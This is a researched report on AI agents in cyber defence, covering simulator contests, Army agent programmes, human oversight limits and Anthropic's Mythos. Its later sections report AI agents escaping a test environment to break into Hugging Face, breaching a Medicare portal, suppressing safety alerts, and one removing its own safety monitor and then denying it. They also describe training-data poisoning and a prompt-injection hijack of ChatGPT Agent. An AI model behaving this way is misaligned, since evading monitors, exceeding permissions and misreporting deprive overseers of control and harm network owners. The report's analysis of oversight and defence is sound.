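*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary factory's network of 13 machines in three zones: one for ordinary users, one for the servers that support them, and one containing the operational server that the factory depends on. The attacker starts every game with full control of one user machine, and the defender can never remove the attacker from that machine.

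The attacker is one of three scripted programs. B-line has the network's layout and heads straight for the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over each zone before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone.

Each turn the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which pair a type of action with a machine:

- **Monitor** scans the whole network, and **Analyse** examines one machine closely.
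- **Decoy** sets up a fake service that wastes the attacker's time.
- **Remove** deletes the attacker's programs, but fails once the attacker has full control of the machine.
- **Restore** returns a machine to a clean state. It works even against full control, but it interrupts whatever the machine was doing.

The defender never sees the true state of the network, only alerts, and simulated users set off some false ones.

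### When tolerating an intruder scores better

The organisers score every turn with a formula:

**Reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × I**

H is the number of ordinary machines the attacker fully controls, and S is the number of servers. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine that turn, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Subtracting 1 from H leaves out the machine the attacker starts with. A perfect score is zero.

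Suppose the attacker takes full control of a second user machine in turn 25 of a 30-turn game. The defender can restore the machine in turn 26 or leave it alone.

| What happens | Turn 25 | Turn 26 | Turns 27 to 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender restores the machine | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| The defender waits and the attacker stays put | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| The defender waits and the attacker controls a server from turn 28 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.4 | −3.6 |

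If restoring the machine would stop the intruder from moving to the server, restoring is worthwhile only when the chance of that move is above one in six. Restoring looks better when more turns are left, because the penalty for an intruder on a user machine takes ten turns to equal the penalty for a restoration, and on a server it takes one turn.

A commander might find that exchange rate wrong in either direction. If the user machine holds next week's flight plans, one turn of enemy control may be too many, and the formula contains no penalty for stolen information. If somebody is using the machine to direct a rescue, interrupting them could do far more harm than a one-point penalty reflects. The designers had to choose some numbers, but training turns those numbers into behavior that nobody has written down as rules. An officer who saw the defender ignore an intruder could not tell whether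 it had failed to detect the intruder or had detected it and left it alone because removing it would lose more points.

CAGE 4, released in 2024, makes the penalties depend on the mission. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, five defenders protect a military base that coordinates drone patrols. When a user in one of the base's two operational zones cannot work, the defenders normally lose one point, but they lose ten while that zone's mission is under way. Restoring a machine takes five turns, so restoring one mid-mission could lose the defenders tens of points. This is closer to how a commander would think, but someone still had to choose the tenfold increase.

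### Winning methods and scores

The winners of CAGE 1 trained one defender against the attacker B-line and another against the attacker Meander, then trained a third program to choose between the two defenders. GCHQ funded the programme that supported the winners, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A team from Cardiff University won CAGE 2 with a similar design. The runner-up, an entry from Apple, had 37 separately trained models vote on each action (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, *Beyond CAGE*, 2022).

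| Defender in CAGE 2 | Total score |
|---|---|
| Cardiff University (first place) | −54.57 |
| Apple (second place) | −57.14 |
| Organisers' own learned defender | −95.47 |
| A fixed rule that only restores machines | −823.89 |
| Random actions | −2,015.61 |
| No action | −3,112.20 |

Each total is the sum of average scores from games of 30, 50 and 100 turns against the different attackers. Cardiff's defender lost 98% fewer points than a defender that did nothing. The restore-only rule did badly partly because it restored machines even when nobody was attacking. Subtracting its published scores against B-line and Meander from its total leaves about 165 points lost over 180 turns against Sleep, which never attacks. Only restoring loses points when nobody attacks, so the rule must have restored a machine in roughly nine out of ten of those turns.

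Apple's team also trained a defender that received no false alarms and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, no better than Cardiff's defender, which had neither advantage. The attackers were so predictable that defenders had little room left to improve.

Learned defenders did not win every competition. In CAGE 3, which simulated a network of drones whose links kept changing, the best entries used hand-written rules, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023).

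The scores of CAGE 4 are harder to interpret. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, re-ran its two publicly available defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and got scores close to the published ones, about −191 and −131. But the margin of uncertainty around each score was about 20 points wide, while first and second place on the leaderboard were less than five points apart. They also found that the simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even when it discards the order because the defender is busy. This deduction is missing from the official penalty tables but made up 41% of KEEP's losses.

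### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

Wolk and colleagues tested their defenders on altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. When they swapped the operating systems of two servers, their best entry's losses tripled, from 57 to 172 points. Each position in the entry's input stood for a particular machine, so what it had learned about those servers, such as which decoys work on them, was now wrong. The restore-only rule scored almost the same because it did not rely on learned information. The team considered another test more realistic, since a defender would usually know which operating systems its servers run. In that test, they gave the attacker some extra routes between zones, and the same entry's losses rose by only about a quarter.

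They also changed Meander so that it sometimes wasted turns attacking machines it already held. This made it weaker against an undefended network, which lost 18% fewer points. But five of the six learned defenders lost more points, because the new version also tried to retake machines it had lost, a tactic they had never faced. They still did far better than the restore-only rule.

Rice and colleagues changed the CAGE 4 attacker to focus on disrupting services, and both defenders' losses rose about sixfold. This increase overstates how badly the defenders handled an unfamiliar attacker, because the new attacker was also built to do more damage.

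### Changing the reward

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) asked whether the CAGE penalties teach the right behaviour. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the work. The researchers trained some defenders on the standard CAGE 2 penalties and others on a much simpler reward of one point for each turn with no machine compromised and the attacker still in the user zone. All the defenders faced the B-line attacker in a faster, debugged copy of the CAGE 2 simulator.

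| Average per 100-turn game | Standard penalties | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Machines restored | 86 | 66 |
| Restorations in the middle (server) zone | 57 | 3 |
| Times the attacker gained full control in that zone | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Under the standard penalties, the defenders mostly fought over the servers, which fits a formula that weights a user machine at a tenth of a server. Under the simple reward, they fought in the user zone and used the disruptive Restore action less, even though it carried no penalty. The researchers recommend simple rewards tied directly to the goal.

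As the last row shows, the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often under the simple reward as under the standard penalties. The simple reward's worst 5% of games were also worse. A commander who cares about that server above everything else might therefore choose the standard version, despite the advice above.

Weak training may also explain part of the difference, since Bates and colleagues kept the default training settings. Under the CAGE 2 formula, a defender that restores 86 machines loses at least 86 points, while the best competition entries lost 11 to 14 points in games of the same length against the same attacker. The standard penalties can therefore produce a clumsy defender, but they don't always do so.

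### Language models as defenders

Reinforcement learning produces a defender that cannot explain its actions and has learned to defend only the network it trained on. A language model might do better on both counts. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested several in CAGE 4, translating the simulator's data into text and asking for an action with a reason. A team of only language models scored worse than KEEP and took 104 times as long. Early on, a model interpreted "Remove" as disconnecting a machine, until the instructions defined the term.

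These results are weak evidence about current models, because the full team ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even then, and each test consisted of only two games. The slowness also matters less than it sounds, since the models needed only seconds for each turn and human intruders take minutes to spread. Research on the idea continues with military funding. The US Military Academy and DARPA, the Department of Defense's research agency, supported *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026).

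### DARPA's contests for finding and repairing flaws

DARPA has run two contests in which programs looked for vulnerabilities and repaired them. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016, seven systems attacked and patched software without human help. The software ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had written for the event. Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, won $2 million and then came last in a contest against human hackers.

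The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. DARPA (2024) reported that entrants in the semifinal a year earlier found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found one real flaw in the database program SQLite. In the final, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43.

Teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, but official sources give different totals for the number planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counted 70, which means teams found 77% and patched 61%. Later official figures use a total of 63, which raises those shares to 86% and 68%. One source for the later total is *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the government health research agency that co-sponsored the contest. DARPA describes the 68% as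 a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it must be a share of all those planted, because 43 out of 54 is 80%.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The often-quoted cost of $152 is per successful task, and writing a report on a flaw could count as a task. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. This figure is higher partly because the teams duplicated one another's work, but it is still within the range that companies pay outside researchers for reporting a single serious flaw.

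Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported that the third-placed team mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the contest's percentages are best read as a minimum for what AI can do now. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had used their systems to find 83 more flaws in over 30 widely used projects. Frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos have gone further.

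DARPA's results carried over to the outside world more easily than the CAGE scores because a flaw in real code is still a flaw after the competition ends, and a developer can check a patch by running the program. Nobody can check a decision to isolate a server in the same way, because whether it was right depends on what the attacker would have done next and how badly people needed the server.

### From the simulator to a live network

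Rice and colleagues know of no working network whose defender learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies do automate responses, but with fixed rules that people wrote.

A defender trained in a simulator faces different conditions on a real network. Attackers adapt and don't take turns. Logs are messy, so other software has to translate them into the terms the defender was trained on, and that software makes mistakes. Users do odd things at all hours. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) point out in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* that there is no agreed measure of how faithfully a simulator copies a network, so researchers cannot say how large the gap is.

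*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far. The researchers trained automated defenders in a simulator and then moved them to 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, with real operating systems and real security logs. An automated attacker had two hours, while simulated employees worked on the network. The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same job. The table gives the average total of damage by the attacker and disruption by the defender in each two-hour attack, so lower is better.

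| Defender | Attacker exploring widely | Attacker taking a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned defender | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned defender trained with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the direct attack, every automated defender produced a worse result than having no defender. The best of them prevented about 1,200 points of damage but caused about 4,200 points of disruption, mostly by reacting to false alarms. It was trained with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the rate in the test network was about 3.3%. People did much better because they ignored most false alarms, though five people are too few for a precise comparison. As in CAGE, the result also depends on how the scoring weighs disruption against damage, and this network's owners rated availability highly.

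Simulation is still useful for ruling out defenders. One that fails against a scripted attacker should not run on a live network, and a failure in simulation does no real harm. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. If a defender plays 1,000 games without shutting down a vital machine, the usual 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about three games in 1,000. That limit holds only for networks and attackers like those in the simulator, and an attacker who studies the defender will look for situations it has never met.

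Researchers have proposed stricter tests. Bates and colleagues want evaluators to vary who moves first in each turn, count machines that the attacker held only briefly, and report the worst games as well as the average, along with how much the results vary when training is repeated. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its training program and got final scores between −317 and −190, so certifying one trained copy gives little assurance about the next. They also ask developers to publish the exact software, attacker and scoring rules behind each result.

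Explanations of an automated defender's decisions would also help, but the methods for producing them are not ready. Nyberg and colleagues tried to imitate their defender with a decision tree that an expert could read, but the tree did not fully capture what the defender had learned.

These competitions do not replace a trial on the network the defender will protect. An organisation could first run the defender there without letting it act, and compare its proposals with staff decisions. This would measure its false alarms on real traffic without risking the network, but it would not show how an attacker responds once the defender starts disconnecting machines.

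## The US Army's AI agents for network defence

The CAGE entrants tested their defenders in a simulator, but US Army Cyber Command already has AI agents working on a live network. The command defends the Army's part of the Department of Defense Information Network, which connects American forces worldwide, and it also attacks adversaries' networks. In April 2026 it set up a small unit called Task Force Lexington to build agents for this work.

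Most of what is public about the unit comes from the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that he revealed it at a conference in August 2026. He said the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", and that a team of eight to ten people had taken about 45 days to create and train agents that copied human workflows. No outside body appears to have checked these figures, and it is unclear whether an "element" is one agent or a group of them.

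Eubank also said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones AI companies sell. He cited their running costs and the lack of AI governance. The command has not named the models it uses instead. Less capable models may be easier to contain, but they probably make more mistakes.

### Training agents for human jobs

Each agent has a work role that already exists for people, such as host analyst, which involves examining individual machines for signs of an intruder. Eubank described the training in *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by AFCEA, a military communications association. An agent has a job qualification record and trains to the same standard as a person in the role. It then goes on a mission "with a human watching", and when it makes a mistake, staff teach it the right way and it retrains.

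By October the task force had "mapped out" a full Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such teams normally consist of people who hunt for intruders on military networks. The agents practise in a sandbox, a closed test environment where mistakes do no harm, and staff let them into the Army's network "over time".

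Modelling agents on human jobs makes them easier to test. The Army already knows what a good host analyst does, so testers can set an agent the same tasks and compare its results with those of people. But the qualification standards were written for people. If a person can recognise ten kinds of intrusion, an examiner can reasonably assume that they will apply some common sense to an eleventh. An agent might pass the same test and then fail on a case that no trained person would get wrong. If the Army uses copies of one agent in several teams, all of them will have the same weakness.

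The accounts and tools an agent can use determine what it is able to do, whatever work role it has trained in. A host analyst agent with an administrator's password, for example, can change settings on every machine that the password opens. Eubank told the August conference that because every agent trains in a work role, "there's no rogue things going on here", but that conclusion does not follow. The Army would have to limit the agents' permissions separately, with controls that the agents cannot change.

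### Daily checks and the governance board

The command's oversight has four parts, which Eubank and the press have described in general terms:

| Step | What the command describes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Daily check | Each team of agents checks in with a human team, which reviews its work | Whether a person approves each action before it takes effect |
| Retraining | Staff correct mistakes and train the agent again | Whether they then repeat the tests it had already passed |
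| Board decision | A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised | How many errors the board will accept |
| Looser guardrails | The command reduces restrictions in stages | What would make it tighten them again |

In October Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded" with a human in the loop, MeriTalk reported. But in August he had said that people were "in and on the loop". Being on the loop usually means watching a system and stepping in when something goes wrong, and a daily check is closer to that than to approving each action. If an agent wrongly disconnects a machine at 9 a.m., a 5 p.m. review comes too late for anyone who needed the machine in between. Daily review suits work such as drafting reports or sorting logs, where correcting a mistake can wait a few hours.

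Retraining fixes only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and it can disturb skills the agent already had. When Rice and colleagues retrained one CAGE defender three times, they got widely different scores. The command has not explained what it means by "retraining", which could be something milder, such as rewriting an agent's instructions. Either way, a corrected agent is a new version, and its earlier test results may no longer apply.

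The governance board has the most important job. Ceder reported in Military Times that it decides whether an agent may continue a task without human intervention. The board predates the task force, and Roman (2025), in *Forging the Future*, traced its oversight to QUESCRIBE, a program that reviews documents before publication. That experience is limited preparation for decisions about isolating servers, where a mistake can stop an operation rather than just cause embarrassment. The command has published neither the board's criteria nor any of its decisions about agents.

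The command's plans have also sped up. In 2025 its roadmap included "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". A year later the Army was buying software to respond to attacks autonomously. For attacks on other countries' networks, the command wants agents that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to contract documents described in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

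In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argue that agents are changing cyber operations faster than the means of using them responsibly are developing. They call the result a "control deficit" and count weak governance and a lack of trust between operators and agents among its causes.

### Project Griffin

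Task Force Lexington's agents work under supervision for now. Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, aims to stop an intruder before an operator acts. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said this was so that a "human operator doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

Project Griffin grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, described in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Pugh told AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* that the Army asked 14 companies how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. The Army's call for proposals in August drew 108 submissions in about a week. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project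 Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reported that in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. That is a small sum for the US military, so Griffin is still an experiment.

Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* describes the system the Army asked for, called IRON, which takes in alerts from the Army's sensors. When suspicious behaviour passes a set threshold, IRON examines the context and decides whether the threat is genuine. It then orders existing security tools to act, for example by isolating a machine or blocking traffic, and creates a service ticket so that staff can trace what it did.

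DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that the Army also wants to control IRON through adjustable "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response, a "master kill switch" and an "undo" function. It would be able to take seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to vulnerability patches.

Suppose IRON is 93% confident that an intruder controls the computer that dispatches medical helicopters at an Army base. The threshold for isolating a machine is 90%, so IRON disconnects the computer. If that is a mistake, an operator can press "undo" and reconnect it within minutes, but the dispatcher may miss a call in the meantime. The kill switch would not help, because it stops only pending actions. A faulty patch can be harder to reverse than a block, since other software may by then depend on the new version.

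The Army could reduce the danger by basing each machine's confidence threshold on what the machine does. It might let IRON isolate a spare laptop at 70% confidence but require a person's approval to isolate the helicopter computer at any confidence level. Someone would have to keep an accurate list of which machines matter as this changes during an operation.

The 93% confidence figure also needs testing, because it is the system's own estimate and is useful only if about 93 in every 100 such judgements are right. Real intrusions are rare, so the Army will have few confirmed cases to check against. It can stage attacks to get more, but staged attacks may be easier to recognise than real ones.

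The Army has not decided how much autonomy IRON will have. In August, Pugh spoke of responding together with an operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. By October, he was describing an autonomous response within limits set by an operator. Eubank, whose command will run the system, asked, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" Unlike MonsterMind, Griffin would act only on its owner's network.

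### What Panoptic Junction's detection rate leaves out

An automatic response depends on accurate detection. The Army's best-known detector is Panoptic Junction, an AI monitoring platform. It learns how a system is built, uses threat intelligence to identify where it is most vulnerable, and directs monitoring tools there.

Roman reported that the prototype had an "87% success rate in detecting malicious activity". She was the command's chief of public affairs, and her article quotes her praising QUESCRIBE, so the figure comes from Army publicity, not an independent test. In October 2026 Pugh put the rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA, which took the figure from National Defense magazine.

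Neither figure comes with a false positive rate. Suppose the platform examines a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and detects 87 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events, it also raises 9,999 false alarms:

**87 ÷ (87 + 9,999) = 0.9%**

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless events, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all its alarms would be real. The detection rate is 87% in both cases, and a detector that flagged every event would detect 100% of attacks. The same base-rate problem affected SKYNET.

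In this example, raising the detection rate from 87% to 90% would catch three more malicious events a day, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would spare staff 9,900 false alarms. Once a system like Griffin acts on the alarms, each false one can cut off a working machine or block a soldier's account, so the unpublished false positive rate matters more than the published detection rate.

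The size of the test also affects how reliable the detection rate is. Detecting 13 of 15 staged attacks gives a rate of 87%, as does detecting 870 of 1,000, but with only 15 attacks the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 98%. Even a large test would not show how well the platform handles attackers whose methods it has never seen. The 12-month production pilot that the Army planned after the prototype should have produced better figures, but the Army does not appear to have published any beyond Pugh's estimate.

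### What a human checker can verify

Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. He gave no details of the task or the quality of the results. If he is right, each daily human check would have to cover about three months of an officer's work, which would be hard to do in the time available.

Six months is about 125 working days, so a checker working at an analyst's normal pace could redo 1.6% of the agent's work in the two days the agent takes. Checking is usually quicker than doing the work, but even at ten times that pace, one person would need about 12 days to check everything. By then the agent could have finished six more jobs of the same size.

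If the agent reports an intrusion, a checker can still use the time available to open the log entries it cites and see whether they exist and support the claim. Ordinary software can compare every action with the agent's permissions. A checker cannot easily verify a report that a machine is clean, because the only way to be sure the agent missed nothing is to search the machine again.

Checking a random sample of an agent's work can catch common errors but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose an agent examines 5,000 machines and a person re-examines 100 of them. If the agent got 50 machines wrong, the sample has nearly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. If the agent's only mistake was missing the one machine an intruder is using, the sample has a 2% chance of including it.

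People also tend to accept the output of the machine they are checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

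The command planned a training event for September 2026 to teach its workforce "fundamental AI" and what the technology can and cannot do. If Horowitz and Kahn's result applies to soldiers, a short course could move some of them from distrust to overconfidence. But their participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may behave differently.

Newer research suggests that errors in AI advice can mislead professionals even after they have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the doctors who got the unaltered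 advice. The trial was small and about medicine, but an Army checker similarly has to spot plausible mistakes in fluent text with limited time.

The Army could measure the problem by planting known errors in its agents' reports and counting how many the checkers catch. It could also have checkers record their own judgement on some cases before they see the agent's. Both would use up some of the time that the agents save.

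### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

So far the mistakes have been accidents, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. Brian Hermann manages cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Department of Defense's network. He wants AI to take over 75% to 80% of a defender's routine work, and thinks some defensive decisions will have to be made too fast for a person to approve them. But according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*, he said the department was not ready to let AI make such decisions independently at scale, because an adversary might poison the AI or hijack its decisions.

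An attacker can poison a detector's training data so that it treats an intrusion as normal. The attacker can also exploit an agent that learns from its supervisors' corrections. If the attacker sets off the same harmless-looking alarm every night, a tired supervisor may eventually teach the agent to ignore it.

A small amount of bad data may be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of language models of different sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The largest model needed no more of them than the smallest, even though it was trained on far more text. This suggests that a large body of clean data protects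 a model less than one might expect. But gibberish is harmless, and the result does not show that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

Attackers can hijack a running agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in emails or file names. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a hijacking of this kind on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers combined the hijacking with ordinary software flaws, and that the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers had first thought the software flaws useless to an attacker, but they became dangerous when combined with the hijacking. OpenAI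 worked with the testers to fix the problems, so the success rate does not describe today's products.

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains whatever powers its owner gave it. Wayne Sok, an Army product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned companies interested in Griffin about this risk. If vulnerable agents are "roaming around" the network, he said, "that just made it worse".

Restricting IRON to seven kinds of action would limit the damage, provided that software outside the language model enforces the restriction. But one of the defensive actions the Army wants is isolating machines, and an attacker could try to paralyse a base by getting IRON to isolate the machines there. Requiring a person's approval to isolate more than a set number of machines in an hour would address that threat, but IRON would also reach the limit when responding to a real attack on many machines.

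### The company agents that got out

The Army announced its agents during a series of incidents at AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the break-in happened on 11 July and the company shut the intruders out two days later. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the intruders were its own models.

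Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), added that the models had compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, and attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

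Two cases in October did less damage but bear more directly on oversight. On 3 October an OpenAI agent repairing a testing system had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat service. It applied the instruction to safety alerts as well and suppressed them. Three days later another agent removed its own safety monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October. It said that the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions "as permission to weaken them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

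OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was still investigating whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to avoid monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with the monitoring switched off. For a commander, clearer instructions would help with an overzealous agent, but an agent that avoids monitoring needs a monitor it cannot access.

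Military officials cite the company incidents partly as a preview of enemy attacks. Sok called the Hugging Face case a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it, so a deliberate attack could be worse. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, also drew a lesson for the agencies' own systems. About 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries top-secret intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov, he argued that without clear limits on what AI may do there, one system's actions could affect everyone connected. Pugh acknowledges the risks but does not think they should delay the Army, because its enemies will use the technology anyway.

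Eubank says that none of his agents "have strayed to this point", which he credits to a "tight framework". This may well be true, since his agents have narrow jobs and close supervision, whereas OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had reduced their safeguards. But the October cases involved ordinary coding work, and one of those agents gave a false account of what it had done. The command can report only the straying it detects, so Eubank's claim is reliable only if it has monitors that the agents cannot switch off, and he has not described any.

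His record also covers only about six months under tight restrictions, which the command intends to loosen. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). The command does not appear to have announced any outside assessment of its agents.

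## Anthropic's Mythos model at the NSA

Army Cyber Command avoided commercial frontier models, but the NSA was using one of the most powerful within weeks of its release. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The general-purpose language model is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the programs that use a vulnerability to break in. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations, most of them through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software before models with similar abilities become common.

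Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the NSA was among the model's users but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect American banks and power plants, was not. The NSA, which both defends networks and breaks into them, therefore had the model before an agency that only defends them. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reported that the NSA scanned its own systems and looked for flaws in Microsoft's software.

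That spring General Rudd set up a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force to work out how to run AI models from several companies safely on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises a Politico report citing three unnamed people, who said that a Cyber Command officer would lead the task force and the NSA's AI Security Center would supply most of the technical expertise. The task force does not appear to have published any findings.

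### How the model finds a flaw

On the day of the release, Anthropic's researchers published their method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be and runs the program to test the guess. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and supplies an input that triggers it. To save time, the model first ranks the program's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, and separate copies work on different files. Another copy then checks whether each reported flaw is real and important.

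One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It marks unused entries with the number 65,535. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so no slice gets that number, but nothing in the code prevented it. If somebody made a frame with 65,536 slices, FFmpeg would mistake an unused entry for part of the last slice and write data outside the memory it should use. People and automated tests had missed this for 16 years.

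A developer can fix the flaw by limiting the number of slices and test the repair with the triggering video, but an attacker can send the same video to a victim. The video would probably only crash the program, though Mythos is also good at writing exploits that use flaws to break into systems. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

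Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to find and exploit software flaws. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at fixing flaws, so a company cannot easily sell the defensive ability alone. It can train a model to refuse some requests, but a request to find a program's flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the program's developer or an attacker.

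Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix code before releasing it, but think attackers could gain in the short term. Anthropic sells the model, so its forecasts should be treated with some caution. Its reports of flaws are easier to trust, because FFmpeg's developers have already fixed three of the flaws.

### The test on classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and said Rudd had told him this. The remark spread online as news that an AI model had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who had quoted the remark, then explained that Warner was describing an authorised test, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Warner had been arguing for earlier testing of new models.

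An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, which SecurityWeek carried. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses. SecurityWeek reported that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

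Both accounts indicate that agencies tested Mythos on classified systems and that it found flaws quickly. The claim that it broke into "almost all" of them rests on a senator's retelling of a private briefing. Neither account specifies what the testers gave the model at the start. If it had the source code and an employee's password, its task would have been far easier than an outsider's. Classified networks are also normally cut off from the internet, so a foreign attacker would first have to get inside, although a disloyal employee would already be inside.

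### Reported use against foreign networks

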